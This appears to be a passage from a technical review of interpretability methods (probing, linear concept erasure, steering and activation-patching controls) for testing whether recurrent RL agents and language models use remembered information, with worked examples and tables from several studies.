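Projecting out one probe direction often leaves some information about the cue. Suppose a left cue adds 1 to each of two units and a right cue subtracts 1 from each. Independent noise has a standard deviation of 1 in unit one and 2 in unit two. The best linear probe, w = (4, 1), gives the less noisy unit four times the weight and is 87 per cent accurate. After we project out w, a newly fitted probe is still 65 per cent accurate.

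Elazar and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, training a new probe after each projection and removing its direction as well. If the columns of W are the directions removed so far, each of length one and at right angles to the others, the combined edit is

h′ = h − W Wᵀh

The researcher stops when a new probe scores at chance on held-out episodes. Each round removes a whole dimension of the hidden state, including any information other than the cue that the network stores there. In the two-unit example, the second round removes the rest of the cue but also empties the hidden state.

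Least-squares concept erasure removes the linearly readable cue in one step. It uses the vector c, which contains the covariance of each hidden unit with the cue label. With two equally common cues, c points from the average right-cue state to the average left-cue state. Let w be the weights of a least-squares probe without a penalty, w = Σ⁻¹c, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden units. The edit is

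h′ = h − c(w·h)/(w·c)

LEACE moves each hidden state by an amount set by the probe's reading, but along c, the direction between the average states after the two cues, instead of along the probe's weight vector w. The two averages then coincide, so a linear probe can do no better than make the same prediction for every state. Among linear edits that achieve this, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change to the hidden states.

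In the example, c = (1, 1), and the edited state is (h₁ − h₂)/5 times the vector (1, −4). The cue adds the same amount to both units, so it cancels in h₁ − h₂, and one erasure step removes it while keeping one of the two dimensions. In other networks, a nonlinear trace of the cue can survive this edit, so success after erasure does not prove that the agent did not use the cue.

If the agent fails after an erasure, the researcher must check whether any change of the same size would have had that effect. Projecting out a random direction is too weak a control. In a network with 128 units, a random direction typically contains only about 9 per cent of the hidden state's length, while a direction that carries the cue may contain far more. A fairer control moves each state as far as the erasure did:

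h′ = h ± r |w·h|/‖w‖

Here r is a random unit vector perpendicular to w, and the researcher chooses the sign at random for each episode. Without the random sign, the edit could move left-cue states one way and right-cue states the other, which would encode the cue along r. If the erasure removed several directions, the control should change the same number. Another useful comparison is to erase a variable the task does not need, such as wall colour.

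Some studies erase the agent's whole memory. Wang, Xue and colleagues cleared their agent's summary every time it was rewritten. In a T-maze with a 128-square corridor, where the agent normally always succeeded, clearing reduced its success rate to that of an agent that always makes the same turn. We would expect this if the agent used the summary to remember the cue, but clearing also removes everything else in the summary. On the card-counting task, the cleared agent did worse than an agent trained without a lasting summary, so part of its loss in performance must come from giving the policy a kind of input it had not learned to handle.

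Shchendrigin and colleagues' main agent combines an LSTM with a set of memory slots, and a learned gate mixes information from both before it reaches the policy. When they cut off the slots, the success rate fell by 0.24 in a series of 20 corridors, and by 0.17 and 0.28 in two mazes where floor markers change the meaning of the cue. In the second maze, probes could still read the original cue from the LSTM's hidden state with a score of 0.98. The agent evidently benefited from the slots, but the lower success rate does not show that it used their copy of the cue. The policy may have depended on other information from the slots, or on the usual mixture of the two sources.

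When the researchers passed on only the contents of the slots, the agent's success rate was at most 0.26. In the mazes with a single left or right turn, an agent that reaches the junction and guesses would succeed about half the time, so this edit must have disrupted more than the memory of the cue.

### When to make the edit

In a recurrent network, later steps can restore information that the researcher has removed from the hidden state. The simplest mistake is to erase the cue while the agent can still see it, because the next observation puts it back. The edit must therefore come after the last step at which the cue is visible.

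Even after an edit removes the cue from the hidden state h_t, another part of the network can restore it. In an LSTM, editing h_t leaves the cell state c_t unchanged, so the cue can reappear in the hidden state one step later.

The two-unit agent with a connection shows how this works. Its unit one slowly loses the cue but keeps passing some of it to unit two, the only unit that the policy head reads. After a left cue, the agent reaches the junction at step ten, and it turns left if its score difference is positive:

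| Edit | Score difference at the junction |
|---|---|
| None | 0.087 |
| Set unit two to zero at step 5 | 0.083 |
| Set unit one to zero at step 5 | 0.004 |
| Set both units to zero at step 5 | 0 |
| Set unit two to zero at step 10 | 0 |

Setting unit two to zero at step 5 removes everything the policy head can read at that moment, but unit one restores almost all of it by the junction. A researcher who made only this edit might wrongly conclude that the agent does not use unit two. The same edit at the junction leaves the agent with no preference. If the agent always takes the higher-scoring action, setting unit one to zero at step 5 also doesn't change which way it turns, because unit two already holds a little of the cue.

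Trained agents can recover in a similar way. When Li and colleagues disturbed an agent's hidden state, it briefly left its usual cycle and then returned. In the card-counting task of Wang, Xue and colleagues, the swapped counts controlled the agent's answers only until the next rewrite of the summary. The answers then moved partly back towards the true counts, probably because the rewards gave the agent some feedback.

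To keep information about the cue from returning to the state after an edit, a researcher can repeat the edit at every step after the cue appears, or edit just before the decision. Repeated edits change the state many times, so the random-direction control must follow the same schedule. The probe may also need refitting at several points in the corridor, since the direction that carries the cue can change.

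Editing the recurrent state just before the decision tests whether the policy uses the stored information at that moment. If the researcher gives the edited state only to the policy head and the recurrent network continues from the original, the test measures only the effect on the immediate action. Editing only the state that the network carries forward tests the effect on later actions. If a cue matters only at the junction, editing the stored cue in the corridor should change the later turn but not the next step forward.

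### Steering a Sokoban agent

Steering adds a multiple of the probe's weight vector to the hidden state:

h′ = h + αw

Suppose the probe is a logistic regression with weights w and bias b, and positive readings mean left. Adding αw to the hidden state h then raises the probe's log-odds for left by α‖w‖². For a right-cue state, setting α = −2(w·h + b)/‖w‖² reverses the sign of the reading and keeps its size. If the agent uses this direction, it should then turn left.

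Bush and colleagues used steering to test whether an agent follows the plans that probes can decode from its network. In their version of Sokoban, the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 board. It cannot pull a box, so a careless push may make the level unsolvable. The agent learned from 250 million steps of experience, without a built-in model of the game or planning algorithm.

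The agent's network has three convolutional LSTM layers, with cell states arranged as a grid. Each layer holds 32 numbers for each square of the board, so researchers can probe one square at a time. Bush and colleagues trained one probe to predict the agent's next step onto a square, and another to predict the direction in which it would next push a box off that square, or "never" if it would not.

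The probes, trained on 3,000 episodes, easily beat the observation-only probes. Giving the observation probe a 3-by-3 patch of squares helped it considerably, but the same change hardly helped the cell-state probe. This suggests that the network had gathered information from around the board and stored the planned move at the square concerned. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the probes' predictions improved as the network continued to compute.

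To change the plan, they added a probe's weight vector for class k, w_k, to the 32 numbers g at square (x, y):

g′_(x,y) = g_(x,y) + w_k

The researchers tested this on two sets of levels designed for the purpose. In the first set, the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and it normally took the short one. They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short path and a direction vector to the first square of the long path. In the second set, they used the box-pushing probe in the same way to make the agent push a box along a longer route. They repeated the "never" edit at every step but stopped the direction edit once the agent had made the corresponding move.

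Each set contained 200 levels, which came from 25 designs in eight rotated or reflected versions. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the longer route. For comparison, the researchers used randomly initialised probes, with vectors scaled to about the same length as the trained ones:

| Layer | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
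|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These averages come from five trained and five random probes. The trained probes gave similar results, but the random ones varied widely. For the agent's path at layer three, the random probes had a mean of 27.8 percent and a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, so at least one of them must have sent the agent along the longer path in more than two thirds of the levels. A researcher who had tried only that random vector would have seen much weaker evidence for the trained probe.

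Random vectors may succeed because the levels offer only two routes. Any edit that steers the agent off the short path could send it along the long one, even if the edit does not encode "never". The results for the box's route at layer three are more convincing, because random vectors almost never produced the longer route, while the trained probes usually did.

The experiment shows that the agent uses plans, but because Sokoban is fully observable, it doesn't show that the agent uses remembered observations. The cell state may carry a plan between steps, but the agent could also recompute the plan from the current observation. To test memory by the same method, researchers would need to steer the agent's representation of a variable it can no longer observe.

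A later study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), examined Sokoban agents with the same architecture more closely. It adapted some of its probes from Bush and colleagues, whose work was published in final form in 2025. Of the probes tested, the one for the future direction of boxes had the strongest effect on the agent's actions when the researchers edited the network. The agent sometimes replaced one plan with another, but the study found no evidence that the agent held several plans at once and compared their values.

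*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) looked for the plan in individual channels, which each hold one number per square. Many channels directly represented the agent's tendency to move in a particular direction, either soon or later in the episode. The study also identified mechanisms that construct the plan. Describing such mechanisms can show how information moves from the cell state to an action, whereas steering shows only that changing the information changes the action.

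Steering needs a random-direction control in other networks too. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, moved the hidden states of a network that predicts the next frame of the video game Breakout. Larger movements along the probes' directions produced larger changes in the predictions, with correlations of at least 0.96. Zhang takes this as evidence that the network uses the probed information, but reports no comparison with random directions. In most networks, a larger movement in almost any direction would also change the output more. The evidence would be stronger if moving the encoded ball to the left made the network predict a ball further left.

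Researchers can also steer a network towards the correct answer. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe to adjust a language model's internal states so that they better indicated whether a verb should be singular or plural. The edit had little effect on the model's overall performance but improved it on sentences designed to test this agreement. The equivalent test for an agent that often turns the wrong way would be to strengthen the correct cue in its hidden state and measure whether it succeeds more often.

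Allchin's steering experiment comes closer to testing memory than the Sokoban experiments do, because the agents had to keep track of digits they could no longer see. Allchin's edits beat random ones in only three of five agents, so a steering result from one agent may not hold for another trained on the same task.

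## How far the interventions can be trusted

Even an edit that outperformed random ones in every agent could still mislead, because the researcher took its direction from a probe. If the probe relies on something that merely accompanies the cue, such as the agent's position in the corridor, the edit changes that instead of the agent's memory of the cue.

### Completeness and selectivity

The objection implies that an edit can fail in two ways, and Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, devised a measure for each. An edit is complete if it fully changes the target variable, and selective if it leaves other variables alone. (This is not the selectivity that Hewitt and Liang defined.)

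Both measures use validation probes, which the researcher trains on different data from the probe that guides the edit. Let p be the validation probe's probabilities for the target variable after the edit, and let TV be half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. Then

completeness = 1 − TV(p, target)

For a swap to "left", the target gives left a probability of 1. For an erasure, the target gives all k values the same probability, and TV is multiplied by k/(k − 1) so that the score still runs from 0 to 1. Selectivity applies the same distance to another variable, whose probabilities are q:

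selectivity = 1 − TV(q_after, q_before)/m

Here m is the largest possible shift. Suppose the validation probe gives left a probability of 0.6 after an erasure in the T-maze. TV is then 0.1 and completeness is 0.8. If the same edit lowers a red-wall probe's output probability from 0.7 to 0.5, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.7, or 0.71.

Canby and colleagues tested six kinds of edit on the language model BERT, which had to choose between verb forms such as "lock" and "locks". The target was whether the subject was singular or plural. The variable to preserve was the number of another noun just before the verb. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, so an edit that does nothing, and is therefore perfectly selective, gets no credit. In BERT's last layer, the best settings gave:

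| Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, sets a new value (one method) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Nonlinear, sets a new value (three methods) | 0.73 to 0.89 | 0.37 to 0.40 | 0.51 to 0.55 |
| Linear, erases the value (two methods) | 0.30 to 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.43 to 0.46 |

No method was reliable in every layer. The nonlinear edits did best in the first nine layers and the linear swap in the last three. More reliable edits generally had a larger effect on BERT's choice of verb.

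Erasure scored poorly partly because of how it was measured. The linear swap used the same classifiers as one of the erasure methods, yet its completeness was three times as high. Canby and colleagues suggest that the validation probes had no training examples resembling an erased state, because every subject in a real sentence has a grammatical number. The scoring is also strict, since about 70 per cent of the subjects were singular and a validation probe that always predicted that proportion would give a completeness of only 0.60. A T-maze with equally common cues avoids this second problem, and the researcher can run episodes with a blank cue to see what the agent's state looks like without one.

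The study first appeared in August 2024 and was published in December 2025. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) then applied the same scores to two other language models, Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M. It used an edit that needs no probe and moves the last hidden state along the difference between the output weights for the wanted and unwanted words. On sentences from the same collection, this edit's reliability was 0.87 in Llama and 0.89 in Pythia, compared with 0.77 and 0.49 for the linear swap.

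Such an edit avoids the objection, but it can't test memory. At the junction it would add a multiple of w_left − w_right to the hidden state, which would make any agent with a linear policy head favour left, even one that has forgotten the cue. An edit along a probe's direction is informative because it might not change the agent's choice.

### Effects that come from the wrong place

A complete edit may still change the agent's turn for reasons unrelated to the cue. If the probe's direction also carries the agent's estimate of its position, the edit may make the agent turn too early and hit a wall, which lowers its success rate. An edit can also produce a hidden state that never occurs naturally.

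Exchanging whole hidden states at least gives the agent a state that the network once produced, but replacing only part of a state does not. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with natural states that fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from the state (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc, 1.41r from the centre. The paper also measures departures from the natural states in three common editing methods.

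Many departures from natural states are harmless because they don't affect the rest of the network, as when Li and colleagues randomised much of their agents' hidden state. Others are harmful, as in another example from Grant and colleagues. A small network separates class A from class B, and the edit adds the average difference between the classes to two B states. The network then classifies both as A. One edited state activates a unit that natural A states also activate, but the other is classified as A only through a unit that no natural state activates. The edit is no larger than the average difference between the classes, so keeping edits small does not guarantee that they are harmless.

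*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, a 2023 study of this illusion, describes a three-unit network that we can restate as a T-maze agent. Units one and three both hold +1 after a left cue and −1 after a right cue. Unit two is always zero. The agent turns left if

2 × unit two + unit three > 0

so it ignores unit one. Now take a right-cue state, (−1, 0, −1), and swap in the left-cue value along the direction (1, 1, 0). The edited state is (0, 1, −1), its score is +1, and the agent turns left. Nothing in the direction of the edit carries the cue that the agent normally uses. The difference in unit one has spilled into unit two, which has never before been active.

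A probe fitted to recorded states would not find this direction, because unit two never varies and so gets no weight. The danger is greater when researchers search for whatever direction changes the output most. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden routes in four language models. The routes were inactive on every prompt in the study, so the researchers knew which edits depended on them. When the models had to choose between "he" and "she", 81 to 100 per cent of the successful edits found by such a search relied on the planted routes, at least for routes that drove single units outside their normal range.

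In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful standard edits depended on units outside their normal range. That is reassuring, but the same test missed nearly all the planted routes that combined normal values in an abnormal way.

Comparing a partial edit with a full exchange can expose some false effects, because changing part of the state should not normally have a larger effect than changing all of it. *Whose Effect Is It?*, published in November 2026, cites a case in which an edit along one direction reduced a language model's preference for the original answer by 46.7 per cent, while exchanging the whole layer's activity scored −8 per cent on the same measure.

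### Missing effects

An agent that uses the cue may also perform just as well after an edit. Barez and colleagues warn that unchanged performance after an erasure does not show that the network doesn't use the information, since the network may hold it elsewhere.

Suppose an agent keeps the cue in two places, a and b, for example in an LSTM and in separate memory slots. Each holds +1 after a left cue and −1 after a right cue, and the agent's preference for left, in log-odds, is a + b. After a left cue:

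| Edit | Preference for left | Correct turns, highest-scoring action | Correct turns, sampled action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 100% | 88% |
| Erase a | 1 | 100% | 73% |
| Erase b | 1 | 100% | 73% |
| Erase both | 0 | 50% | 50% |

If an agent always takes its highest-scoring action, erasing a alone does not change its turns, so a researcher who only counted turns would conclude that the agent does not use a. Erasing b alone would suggest the same about b, although the agent depends on the two together. Recording the action probabilities reveals the loss, because each erasure halves the preference. Steering with a alone is also limited, because changing a from −1 to +1 in a right-cue episode brings the preference only to zero, so the agent guesses.

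After the erasure, the researcher can look for the second copy by fitting a new probe to everything the agent carries forward. This tests whether the information is still there at all. The validation probe of Canby and colleagues, by contrast, stays fixed, so it approximates what a frozen network could still read.

The new probe, trained after erasure, should include a nonlinear version. For example, one unit might hold the cue as +1 or −1, while a second unit holds 0 after a right cue and either +1 or −1, equally often, after a left cue. The second unit has the same average after both cues, so linear erasure removes the cue from the first unit but leaves the second unchanged. A linear probe then finds nothing, but a policy head with a hidden layer can still tell the cues apart by checking whether the second unit is zero.

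The agent may also recover the cue from its surroundings. If it has already drifted towards the left wall when the researcher erases its memory, its next observation reveals the side. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, a 2026 study of language-model agents, deleting an agent's earlier reasoning during an office task lowered its score from 0.87 to 0.81. When the agent had already written its code to disk, clearing the reasoning left the score at 0.76, but the agent then produced two and a half times as much new reasoning. A researcher who looked only at the score would have missed the additional reasoning. In a maze, the equivalent would be extra steps or a walk back to the cue.

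Rebuilding the memory from recent observations removes old information without choosing a direction. *MemJev* (2026) did this for a model that selects subgoals for a separate action policy, clearing its recurrent state before every decision and recomputing it from the last eight frames. The model chose worse subgoals when the evidence it needed was more than eight frames old. This edit doesn't depend on a probe, so it avoids the original objection, but it removes all the older information at once.

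### Decodability and causal effect in other networks

Two studies of networks without an agent's recurrent memory show how far a probe's score and an edit's effect can diverge. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) examined a vision transformer that counts objects. The network divides an image into patches and keeps one vector for each patch and a summary vector that it uses to produce its answer. Twelve layers update all these vectors in turn. On test images, the network counted one to ten black squares and rectangles with 100 per cent accuracy.

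The researchers ran the network on an image with two objects and on a copy with one object removed. They then copied a single vector from one run to the same layer of the other. They did this for 20 pairs of images, and separately trained linear probes to predict the total count from each type of vector:

| Vector | Layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does copying it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
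| Patch with an object | Middle | Poorly | Yes |
| Patch with an object | Last | Over 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary | Middle | About 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary | Last | Yes | Yes |

The first row is the most surprising because the copied patch held an object in both images. Copying its vector still changed the answer from one to two, or from two to one, so the vector must have carried information about the rest of the image.

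Part of the mismatch may come from the probes. Each had only 750 training examples (75% of 1,000 images, with one vector of each type per image) for vectors of 768 numbers, so it could easily have missed a weak signal. Copying also replaced the whole vector, while each probe was trained to predict only one variable. But in an image with four objects, copying one patch never restored the full count, which fits the finding that these patches hold only a rough version of the count.

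Later layers can undo an edit to the middle-layer summary vector because they still write to it from the patches. Much the same happened in the earlier two-unit recurrent agent, where the edit was also undone.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for a mismatch between the features that make up a probe's direction and those that affect the model's answer. They told the language model Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, and used a linear probe that reads whether a statement is true. They broke the probe's direction into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activity as a sum of a few features. They ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features by how closely each aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 2 features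 were in the top 16 of both rankings.

They then removed equally large sets of features and counted how many answers changed. The main test used 16 features per set. A second test used 28, and chose them on one half of the statements before measuring their effect on the other:

| Features removed | Answers changed, main test | Answers changed, separate data |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | 13.0% | 12.2% |
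| On the probe's list only | 6.1% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading nearly five times as much as removing the shared ones, yet changed fewer answers. The size of the edit does not explain why fewer answers changed, since the 16 features closest to the probe made up 13.9 per cent of the activity's length and the shared ones only 5.7 per cent.

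Removing the probe's entire direction still changed 18.1 per cent of answers, and even the probe-only features had far more effect than random ones, so the direction is not irrelevant. Tiwari and colleagues also stress that 86 of 90 changes in one test went from "True" to "False". But the model had originally answered "True" 710 times out of 800, so 12 per cent of the "True" answers changed and 4 per cent of the "False" ones, a smaller difference than the counts suggest. The study covers one layer of one model.

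The same split would make sense for a recurrent agent. It is exact in a linear agent, where we can separate the part of the probe's direction that affects the action scores from the part that never does. In a trained agent, a researcher could calculate how small changes to the hidden state in the corridor affect the turn at the junction, and edit the two parts separately. Researchers do not appear to have tried this on an agent's memory of a past observation, or to have scored such edits for completeness and selectivity. We should not treat the numbers from BERT, Gemma and the vision transformer as estimates for agents, because agents have far smaller networks and can get the information again from their environment.

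### Combining the tests

Defenders of interventions can reply that these errors have different effects, so a combination of tests can distinguish them even when no single test can. For a swap along the probe's direction, the combination has four parts.

The first check is dose-response. The researcher moves the probe's reading a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the way to the value from a donor episode, and records the action probabilities each time. If the agent uses the direction, its preference should move steadily towards the donor's side, and a push the other way should have the opposite effect. An effect that appears only beyond the donor's value needs another explanation, such as a hidden route or a second copy of the memory that the edit has to outweigh.

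The second is a set of random directions, with edits of equal length. One random direction is not enough, because the random results varied widely in Sokoban. The probe's direction would beat 99 random ones by luck 1 time in 100. Random directions also tend to leave the natural range sooner than the probe's does, so it helps to add the difference between two recorded states with the same cue, scaled to the same length.

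Third, the researcher picks a behaviour that should not change. This could be walking to the junction as usual, but a second memory task in the same maze, such as remembering which of two doors is locked, is better. General damage to the hidden state would probably harm performance on that task too.

The last part is a check that the edited state stays within the recorded range. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, flags states whose Mahalanobis distance exceeds 2. This distance measures how many standard deviations a state lies from the average, adjusted for correlations between units. A fixed limit of 2 is too low for a whole hidden state, because with 128 normally distributed units an ordinary state lies about 11 from the average. It is safer to compare the edited state's distance with the distances of recorded states that were not used to estimate the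 average and covariance.

The four parts should produce different patterns:

| Explanation | Larger doses | Random directions | Other behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent uses the direction | Steady shift towards the donor's side | Little effect | Unchanged |
| General damage | More errors of every kind | Similar errors | Worse |
| A second copy | Partial shift within the range | Little effect | Unchanged |
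| A hidden route | Often a sudden shift outside the range | Usually little effect | Often unchanged |

Hidden routes are the hardest to exclude. In the three-unit agent, the preference for left rises steadily from −1 to +1 as the dose increases, so the edit passes the first test. Checking each unit's range would reveal the hidden route, because unit two is always zero in normal runs. But Liu and Chen found that two common measures of distance from the recorded states poorly identified edits that succeeded through a planted route, with AUCs between 0.20 and 0.62. The states produced by those edits were often closer to the recorded states than those produced by genuine successes.

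They did better by limiting each later unit in the network to the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, then measuring how much of the model's preference disappeared. This identified wrong-route successes with an AUC of at least 0.82 when single units left their range, but it was unreliable when each unit's value was normal and only the combination was unusual. For an agent, the researcher would apply the limits to the policy head and to the hidden states between the edit and the turn.

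If the swap has no effect, the agent may still be using the cue, even if the experiment passes these checks. To find out, the researcher must also erase every copy of the cue that a new linear or nonlinear probe can find, keep the surroundings from revealing the side, and see whether the agent still turns correctly.
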